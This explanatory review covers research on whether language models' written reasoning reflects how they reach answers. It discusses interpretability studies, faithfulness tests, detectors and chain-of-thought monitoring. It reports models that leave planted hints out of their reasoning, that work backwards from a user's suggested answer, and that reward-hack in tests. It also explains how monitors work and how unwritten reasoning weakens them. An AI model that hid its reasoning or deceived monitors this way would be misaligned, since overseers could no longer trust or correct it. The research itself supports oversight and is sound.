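In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on nine newer models and 1,433 closed-book questions that require several facts. They checked the sub-questions by hand so that badly planned ones could not cause errors. Isolated sub-questions raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 31.7% to 61.0% on one question set. GPT-5.1 scored lower with them on five of the six sets, by up to 7.8 points. It also reasoned before its direct answers, so it may already have been splitting the questions.

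For the strongest models, the method was more useful as a check. The direct answer was much more likely to be wrong when it disagreed with the answer from sub-questions, so Madhwal and colleagues had the model say "I don't know" in those cases. They did not test faithfulness, and agreement between the two answers doesn't show that the sub-questions explain how the model reached the direct answer.

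### Training models to use their reasoning

Recent attempts to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer mostly change the training instead of the prompt. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step with a false statement and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls:

faithfulness of a step = log p(answer | original steps) − log p(answer | steps with the replacement)

It then fine-tunes the model to increase this dependence. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead rewards reasoning that helps another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions, according to Jia and colleagues.

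Jia and colleagues changed which parts of a response the model learns from and kept the reward the same. In their most successful method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a normally trained model did, but the hint appeared in its reasoning in about 90% of those cases. In the normally trained model, such mentions became rarer during training. The method did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints.

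So training can make a shortcut visible without removing it. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training on problems from the same field as the test raised accuracy but did not necessarily improve the faithfulness of the reasoning. All these methods require access to a model's weights. Jia and colleagues tested only models with up to 12 billion weights, on mathematics and code, so their results may not carry over to recalling a birthplace.

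### Does restricting the answer type change faithfulness?

No published study seems to have varied the answer type and measured faithfulness on the same questions. The closest is *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much reasoning models write when their reasoning mode is off. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B the same numerical-answer exam questions in three forms.

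| Form of the question | Accuracy | Reply contained only the answer | Reply contained a reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proposed answer correct, yes or no? | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Open | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

The yes/no form produced far less written reasoning. Its higher accuracy is partly due to guessing, since the earlier correction for random guessing lowers it from 78.9% to about 58%, not far from the score on the open form. But Lei and colleagues make no claims about unwritten computation, and a reply that states no reasoning can't be unfaithful in this sense.

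A separate test began each reply with "The answer is", so that four models had to answer before explaining. Average accuracy fell by 9 points on yes/no questions, 18 on multiple-choice questions and 51 on open ones. This suggests open answers depend most on what the model writes before them. However, the open questions were all mathematics problems and the yes/no questions were not, so the subject may explain the difference.

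A type constraint could make reasoning less faithful by forcing an answer that no step supports. The correct answer to one of Lanham and colleagues' algebra questions was 7.2%. After they inserted a mistake, the model's reasoning arrived at 6%, which was not among the options. The model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. If the question had been open, it could have answered 6%. A list of options also lets a model recognise a familiar answer and write the justification afterwards.

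Restricting the answer type could also make the answer depend more on the stated steps. "Answer with a city" specifies what the reasoning has to establish, so the model may be less likely to write a paragraph about Curie's nationality and then answer "Warsaw" without explanation. Leaving the answer type open doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the steps, since the larger models in the 2023 addition tests often gave the same sum with and without written steps.

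Any comparison would also have to correct for chance. Suppose an edit removes the basis for a share d of the answers, and the model then guesses at random among n options. Some guesses will match the original answer, so

observed share of changed answers = d × (1 − 1/n)

If d is 40%, the researcher would see 20% of the answers change on yes/no questions, 30% with four options and 39.6% with a hundred. The narrower answer type would make the reasoning look less important, even though the answers depended on it just as much. Open answers can produce the opposite error, because a change from "Warsaw" to "Poland" might count as a new answer when only the level of detail has changed.

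## What happens inside a model when it answers a factual question?

A model can recall an intermediate fact and use it in its answer without writing it down. Models from 2024 did this reliably only for some kinds of questions, but the strongest 2026 models can chain several facts this way. The steps a model writes may therefore be unnecessary, which makes it harder to tell whether its answer depended on them.

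Researchers mostly study what happens inside a model by asking it two-step questions, because they know in advance which intermediate fact to look for. A model could answer "What is the currency of the country where Marie Curie was born?" by first recalling Poland. If it does, its internal state should contain a representation of Poland, and replacing that with a representation of France should change the answer from the złoty to the euro.

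### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have used a learned association between the two cities, which often appear together in text.

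A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the activity of individual neurons is hard to interpret. The researchers instead used a *replacement model*, following a method set out in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. It approximates the model's MLP layers with 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. An *attribution graph* then shows which features influenced the answer to one particular prompt. The researchers made it in four steps:

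1. They ran the prompt through the replacement model, copying the original model's attention patterns and adding corrections for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
2. They drew each active feature as a node, with arrows showing how strongly it affected other features and the output.
3. They removed the nodes and arrows that contributed little to the answer.
4. They labelled the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped those with related meanings by hand.

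In simplified form, the graph for the Dallas prompt looks like this:

```
"Dallas"   →  Texas          ─┐
                              ├→  say "Austin"
"capital"  →  say a capital  ─┘
```

The answer type and the entity appear to contribute separately to the answer. The "say a capital" features make the names of capitals in general more likely, and the Texas features do the same for things connected with Texas. "Austin" is supported by both sets of features, much as in the additive account of recall.

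The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing the activity of the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento".

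The swap is strong evidence that the model used Texas as a hidden intermediate step. But the graph also had arrows leading directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut also contributed to the answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Michael Jordan's sport had a similar structure. One pathway depended on features for Jordan and favoured basketball, and another started from the word "sport" and favoured sports in general. The sport pathway was still active when the question was about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, but features for declining to answer outweighed it and the model declined to answer. Without the chat format, the same model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The sport pathway alone can therefore produce a guess of the right type, even when the model has no information about the person. A prompt that requires a sport as the answer and rules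 out "I don't know" could have the same result.

### When the explanation differs from the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph showed two parallel pathways that together gave 95. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

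The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it doesn't show what the model would compute if it wrote the steps first.

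The features for adding 6 and 9 also helped with recall. When the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it combined the volume number with information about when the journal began, and arrived at 1995. Replacing these features with those for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

The model's explanation matched its computation better on a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of a different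 condition it had also represented.

In another case, the misleading step came before the answer. The model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which, according to the graph, it had obtained by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps consistently ended at the new one. When they replaced the cosine with √64, the model wrote 8 whatever answer the prompt suggested.

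In the cosine case, the editing tests would not reveal that the model had worked backwards to get the written 0.8. Changing it to 0.4 might well change the final answer from 4 to 2, but that would show only that the answer depended on the written step.

### Limits of attribution graphs

These cases show what can happen inside a model, but not how often it happens. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from that quarter. They say that even the graphs for these examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

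The graphs take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. In the cosine case, they show how the model used the hint but not why. A graph can also contain a chain of steps that exists only in the replacement model. Changing features in the original model helps rule this out, particularly when the answer changes as predicted. But these interventions can push the model into unusual states. For example, the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to swap Texas for something that was not a US state.

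### Evidence for a hidden step across many questions

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for hidden steps in 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The middle step here is the singer, Stevie Wonder. To measure whether a model had recalled him, they took its internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it directly into token probabilities, as if it came from the last layer:

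recall score = log p(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | internal state)

They then tested each step separately. For the first step, the recall score was higher with "Superstition" than with a song by someone else, such as "Thriller", in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For the second, they changed the model's internal state to raise the recall score. In 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

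This is modest evidence on average, especially since even a tiny change in the right direction counted. But the results varied greatly by type of question, and for up to 23% of the types, evidence for the hidden route appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

The order of the layers may explain why the second step is harder. Suppose a model identifies Stevie Wonder only in a late layer, but stores the fact about his mother in an earlier one. It can't go back to look up that fact before it produces the next token. But if the model writes "Stevie Wonder", the name then passes through all the layers, including the one that stores the fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models retrieved the right middle entity but their later layers often failed to use it.

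When the second step succeeds, certain attention heads seem to carry the middle entity to the answer. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) found heads that mattered when a model had to infer the middle entity, but not when the question gave it. For one question in Korean, copying the internal state from the layer with such a head into another prompt made the model write "Australia", the correct middle entity, in English.

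### Removing shortcuts

A model may answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the phrase often appears near her name in its training data.

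They therefore searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together. They also discarded cases in which a model still gave the right answer after they removed the subject from the question. The Dallas question would fail the first check, since many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. For the remaining questions, they measured

latent composability = share of two-step questions answered correctly, among those for which the model knows both facts

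| Latent composability | Middle step is a country | Middle step is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

With written reasoning, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. The low overall scores mostly reflect questions that go through a year, which make up about 96% of the set. The high scores for countries rest on at most 166 questions, but the gap between countries and years is still large. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years. A model might therefore get from Curie to Poland's currency without written steps, but fail to get from her birth year to something else that happened in 1867.

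Shortcuts matter a great deal to such measurements. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, scores were about three times as high.

### Facts from fine-tuning

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to train models on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

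The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy at combining them was no better than chance. The training included two-step answers about 450 other sets of characters, so lack of practice doesn't explain the failure. The order of the layers doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because Llama 3 8B still failed after it was trained to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second.

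The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one they had already learned. After training on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often answer correctly when asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Balesni and colleagues warn that studies of hidden reasoning can find false successes because of shortcuts, or false failures because of artificial training.

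Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a likely reason for some of the false failures. After fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, a model can say "Japan" when asked for her country, yet name the head of state of her old country. On 213 questions of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 54% when asked about its original facts. The model's internal state at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" still resembled the old country more often than the new one. Fine-tuning had changed the country the model named, but not the representation it used to find the head of state.

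Shi therefore added a penalty to the training:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and e is the original model's state when it reads "This is about Japan". This raised accuracy from 30% to 71%, even though the training included no two-step questions. The second step had been working, but ordinary fine-tuning had not given it the right input. Failures with newly trained facts may therefore be weak evidence about facts that a model learned during its original training.

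That original training doesn't guarantee the ability either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most of the models trained for the experiments stayed close to random guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years. Only the largest, which had 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

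### Rapid progress in 2026

By January 2026, leading commercial models had become much better at answering questions that chain unrelated facts, even when they had to reply with the answer alone. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?"

| Correct answers without written reasoning | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
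| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The figures for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. No model did clearly better than chance on questions that needed four steps. Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test used a workaround that counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that this check missed some hidden reasoning.

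OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Anything from 8 minutes to an hour was possible because few of the tests were still hard for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes. The same group of forecasters had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

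Astra also improved on questions that require a chain of facts. To answer one of them, a model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 tries, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right in 70% of 50 tries and Sol in none. Astra may do better because it passes information through some of its layers more than once, which would give it more chances to look up a fact, but this explanation has not been tested.

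### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from internal states

If hidden steps leave traces inside a model, those traces might reveal when its written reasoning is unfaithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector on this idea. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to produce later:

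word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the state at one layer, J is the average effect of changes at that layer on the final layer, and W converts final-layer states into scores for words. The detector works as follows:

1. A small open model, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, reads the question and the finished reasoning, and software records its internal states at the ends of sentences and clauses.
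2. From pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question, the software finds the words most closely associated with the states for faithful reasoning. These include "text", "provided" and "assess".
3. For new reasoning, it measures how strongly the states match these words, in which layers and at which points in the text, and how the match changes.
4. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful.

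A separate analysis compared the words read from a model's internal states with the words of its written reasoning. On questions about common misconceptions, the two followed more similar paths when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end.

The table shows the detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful reasoning, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell lists the figure for a Qwen model first, then the figure for a Llama model.

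| Reasoning about | Detector | Language model judging the text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with planted hints | 85.2%, 88.4% | 58.1%, 42.5% |
| Algebra | 76.5%, 72.0% | 67.3%, 53.6% |
| Logic | 71.9%, 68.8% | 60.6%, 59.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 76.8%, 77.3% | 57.1%, 47.8% |
| Biology | 64.1%, 62.1% | 44.4%, 47.9% |

The detector clearly beat the judges, but the judges were small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and had their reasoning switched off. A stronger judge might narrow the gap. The detector's scores are also probably slightly too high, because they come from its best-performing configurations.

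The labels behind these scores don't record what happened inside the model that wrote the reasoning, which limits what the scores mean. For the questions with planted hints, the labels record only whether the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it relied on the hint, as in the hint test. The experts in FaithCoT-Bench labeled the other four sets, and they could see only the text.

Models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote much of the reasoning, but the detector records how a separate, small model responds when it reads their text. Those responses depend only on the question and the text, so in these cases the detector is in effect a text classifier. It may still be useful for finding suspicious reasoning, but its accuracy is not evidence that anyone can read a model's hidden computation and detect when the written reasoning contradicts it.

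### What a match or a mismatch shows

Suppose a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", and a graph shows active Texas features. The match shows that the model represented the step it wrote, but that step may not have decided the answer, because the direct link from Dallas to Austin could have been enough to produce it.

Suppose the same model also answers "Austin" without writing any reasoning first. The model then doesn't need the written step, but it may still use the word "Texas" to look up the capital when that word is in the text. A researcher could test this by changing the written "Texas" to "California". If the answer becomes "Sacramento", it depended on the text. If it remains "Austin", the result is ambiguous, as with other edits to written reasoning.

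Claims that a model's stated reasoning doesn't match its computation need similar care. In the cosine case, the researchers had good evidence that the model worked backwards from the hint, because the number it wrote changed as the graph predicted when they changed both the hint and the relevant features. The absence of a written step from the graph is much weaker evidence of a mismatch, because the method misses most of what a model computes.

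## What can stated reasoning be relied on for?

On short factual questions, a model's stated reasoning is most useful as a list of facts that a reader can check. It is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. Stated reasoning can also help developers notice bad behaviour, mainly in tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps.

Each of these uses needs different evidence. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie's family was Polish and that her father taught in Warsaw, and then answers "Warsaw".

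| Use of the reasoning | What has to be true | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining this answer | These facts led the model to "Warsaw", and no major cause is missing | Experiments on this response or on the model's internal state |
| Checking the facts | Curie's family was Polish and her father taught in Warsaw | A biography or another independent source |
| Watching for bad behaviour | The model's reasoning usually gives misbehaviour away | Detection and false-alarm rates on cases where researchers know the truth |

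If the model had actually followed a professor's suggestion, its stated reasoning would not explain how it reached its answer, but both facts about Curie's family would still be true.

### Explaining one answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that stated reasoning can mislead, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable understanding of how a model works. The hint tests support the claim that it is not sufficient, since models often wrote convincing reasoning that left out the cue that had changed their answer.

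How much a reader can infer from reasoning that mentions no cue depends on how often the model mentions cues. If a cue decides a share c of the answers, and the model mentions such cues at a rate m, then

P(a cue decided the answer | no mention) = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + (1 − c)]

Suppose cues decide 20% of a model's answers. If the model mentions the cue in 90% of those cases, a response that mentions no cue has only a 2% chance of having been decided by one. If it mentions the cue in 25% of them, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in a 2025 test, the chance is 16%, so the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that no cue decided the answer. For ordinary questions, nobody knows how often cues decide answers or how often models mention them, because researchers have measured the mention rate only for cues they planted themselves.

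Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer usually needs to know the cause that its written steps left out, even if those steps carried part of a hint's effect, as Zaman and Srivastava found they could.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's written steps as the *state* of its computation rather than an explanation of it. The model starts afresh for every token, and only the text carries information from one step to the next. The paper compares this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each reset. The person would write down whatever helps with the next step. An observer might misread those notes, and wouldn't see the mental work between them.

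Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The program needs all the earlier numbers to get 42, but the list doesn't reveal the rule, which is to multiply the numbers in pairs from opposite ends and add the results:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

So an answer can depend entirely on the written steps even though the steps don't explain it. Levy and colleagues add that the program may use the symbols differently from how a reader would interpret them. For example, a program that added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 from every number it read would work just as well.

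This example is a useful warning against assuming that written reasoning explains an answer just because the answer depends on it, a mistake the editing tests might encourage. But the account overstates how important the written tokens are in general. On easy questions, models often settle on an answer before writing anything. An arbitrary private code is also possible but not usual, because models learn from human text and so strongly tend to use words in their ordinary senses.

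### Watching for bad behaviour

Monitoring doesn't require a full explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Stated reasoning is one kind of evidence. A monitor, usually another language model, reads it and flags anything suspicious for a person or a stricter check.

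Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that monitoring a model's stated reasoning is valuable but imperfect. When models misbehaved in tests, their reasoning often showed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Reading the reasoning has also helped researchers find faulty tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

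Korbak and colleagues place more trust in the reasoning of models trained to reason before answering than in the explanations ordinary chat models give on request. An explanation given on request is part of the reply, and training has shaped replies to look helpful and harmless. Developers of models trained to reason first mostly reward the final result rather than the reasoning, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look good. By this argument, the reasoning produced by a prompt such as "First state the facts you rely on" is less trustworthy, because the facts appear in the reply.

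METR tested how well a monitor works when the reasoning fails the hint test. OpenAI's o3 model read a mathematics problem and another model's reasoning and answer. Without seeing whether the prompt had contained a clue to the answer, it judged whether the other model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the rest. Even for clues that the models could use without any written working, it caught 99% on average. When a model reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it, its reasoning has an obvious gap, whether or not it mentions the clue.

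The test may have been easier than real monitoring. The responses with clues were to problems the models had always failed, while those without were to problems they could sometimes solve, so o3 could have used a problem's difficulty to guess which responses had clues. False alarms also matter more when misbehaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 responses used a clue, a monitor with these rates would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 other responses, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again.

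METR's result probably doesn't apply to simple factual questions. A model can write the same two sentences whether it recalls Curie's birthplace or copies it from a hint. Recalling a fact takes no derivation, so the absence of one doesn't show that the model copied the answer.

Monitoring therefore requires evidence about a whole class of tasks. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer must show before relying on monitoring. The written reasoning must reveal what the model used it to think about, but it need not represent the whole process accurately. Unwritten reasoning is acceptable on harmless tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its output. It treats faithfulness separately.

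The papers by Barez and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues, which share Yoshua Bengio as an author, can therefore both be right. An incomplete account of a model's reasoning can be useless for explaining one answer and still reveal a good share of misbehaviour across thousands of tasks.

### Does the model need the written steps?

How far we can trust a model's stated reasoning depends largely on whether the model could have reached the answer without it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish *necessity*, when a model can't do a task without thinking out loud, from *propensity*, when it can but tends to think out loud anyway. Reasoning that a model writes only out of propensity can still reveal misbehaviour, but finding no misbehaviour in it is weak evidence of safety.

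The necessity comes from the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading models. As in the question about Stevie Wonder's mother, the model can pass a late result back to an early layer only by writing it down. Counting each layer as one step, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is

longest chain ≈ number of layers × (tokens written + 1)

A model with 80 layers can do at most 80 steps in a row before writing its first token, but up to 8,080 after writing 100 tokens. Fixed filler such as "Let me think." doesn't lengthen this sequence, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. It only lets the model do more steps in parallel, which may be enough for recalling a fact, but not for a long calculation.

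METR directly measured whether models needed written reasoning to solve a clue. They gave each model the clue alone and recorded the probability it assigned to the right solution without writing any reasoning. They called a clue trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and classed it as requiring chain of thought if it was 1% or less. They kept only clues that the model solved at least 95% of the time with written reasoning.

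That last condition matters for factual questions. A model that fails without written steps may need them, or it may be unable to do the task even with them.

| Without written steps | With written steps | What the steps may be |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | Usually right | An addition that the answer didn't need |
| Usually wrong | Usually right | Working that the answer depended on, at least in part |
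| Usually wrong | Usually wrong | Invented support for a guess |

**A one-step question about a well-known fact**, such as "Where was Marie Curie born?", belongs in the top row for any strong model. Questions about obscure people and films often belong in the bottom row, because written steps can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave changing dates for the film *Puratchikkaaran*.

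Some one-step facts fall in the middle row, because reasoning can improve recall. Even for these facts, the experiments with filler showed that the model may need the reasoning text but not its content.

Some questions take two steps to answer, such as "What is the currency of the country where Marie Curie was born?" Whether a model needs to write out the intermediate fact depends on the model and the fact. GPT-4o did far better when the unwritten fact was a country than when it was a year, so it might not need to write "Curie was born in Poland" here, but might need to write "Curie was born in 1867" to answer a question about another event of that year. The strongest 2026 models can chain several facts without writing them out, so a step that one model needs may be optional for its successor.

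A model's written steps are most trustworthy in a long calculation. To multiply a dozen large numbers, a model has to store partial products somewhere, and it soon runs out of layers. If it reliably gets such problems right with written working and never without, the answer very probably depended on something in the text. A reader can also check every line. But the text may still omit how the model did each multiplication, just as the Catalan numbers omit the rule that generates them. And if the model can't do the calculation in writing either, its steps may be worthless, like the cosine that Claude 3.5 Haiku derived from the user's suggested answer.

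The steps are least trustworthy for short factual questions because these mostly fall in the top and bottom rows. A model that knows the fact can usually answer without the steps, and when it doesn't know, the steps can make a guess look well founded. The text will read much the same either way.

### The need for written steps is shrinking

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied what makes models better at reasoning without writing. One cause is better *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its standard measure is perplexity:

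perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(right token))

Lower perplexity went with better unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and 8 for a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8. Some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make the content of the reasoning easier to control. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their stated reasoning.

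This is awkward for developers, because lower perplexity is one of their main goals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of the same link and asks every leading company to publish its own figures.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning doubled about once a year. According to MATS, a research training programme, that length passed 3 minutes with GPT-5.5. The later estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra is far above that trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

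Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that this kind of oversight was fragile. They said new architectures could weaken it, as could training that rewards reasoning for how it looks. They did not recommend that companies show users the full reasoning, since complaints about it could push developers to make it look better. Davies and Bearman list five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. Even if each held independently in 95% of cases, all five would hold in only 77%.

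Developers may be able to slow the decline in how much a model's reasoning reveals. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and in models without that problem it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without having produced it, so the training may help less with short factual answers than with long tasks.

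### What a user can check

Chatbot users can't run these experiments, and many commercial systems show them only a summary of the reasoning. But anyone can check the stated facts against an independent source, and this works regardless of how the model arrived at its answer.

Checking stated reasoning means checking whether each fact is true and whether the facts together establish the answer. For example, two release dates are enough to establish which of two films came out later. If a film database confirms both dates, the answer follows, even if the model had selected it before writing either date.

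Curie's father did teach in Warsaw, but that doesn't prove she was born there. Even when every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was correct, most of its answers to hard factual questions were wrong. If the stated facts don't settle the question, the user has to look up the answer itself, in this case Curie's place of birth.
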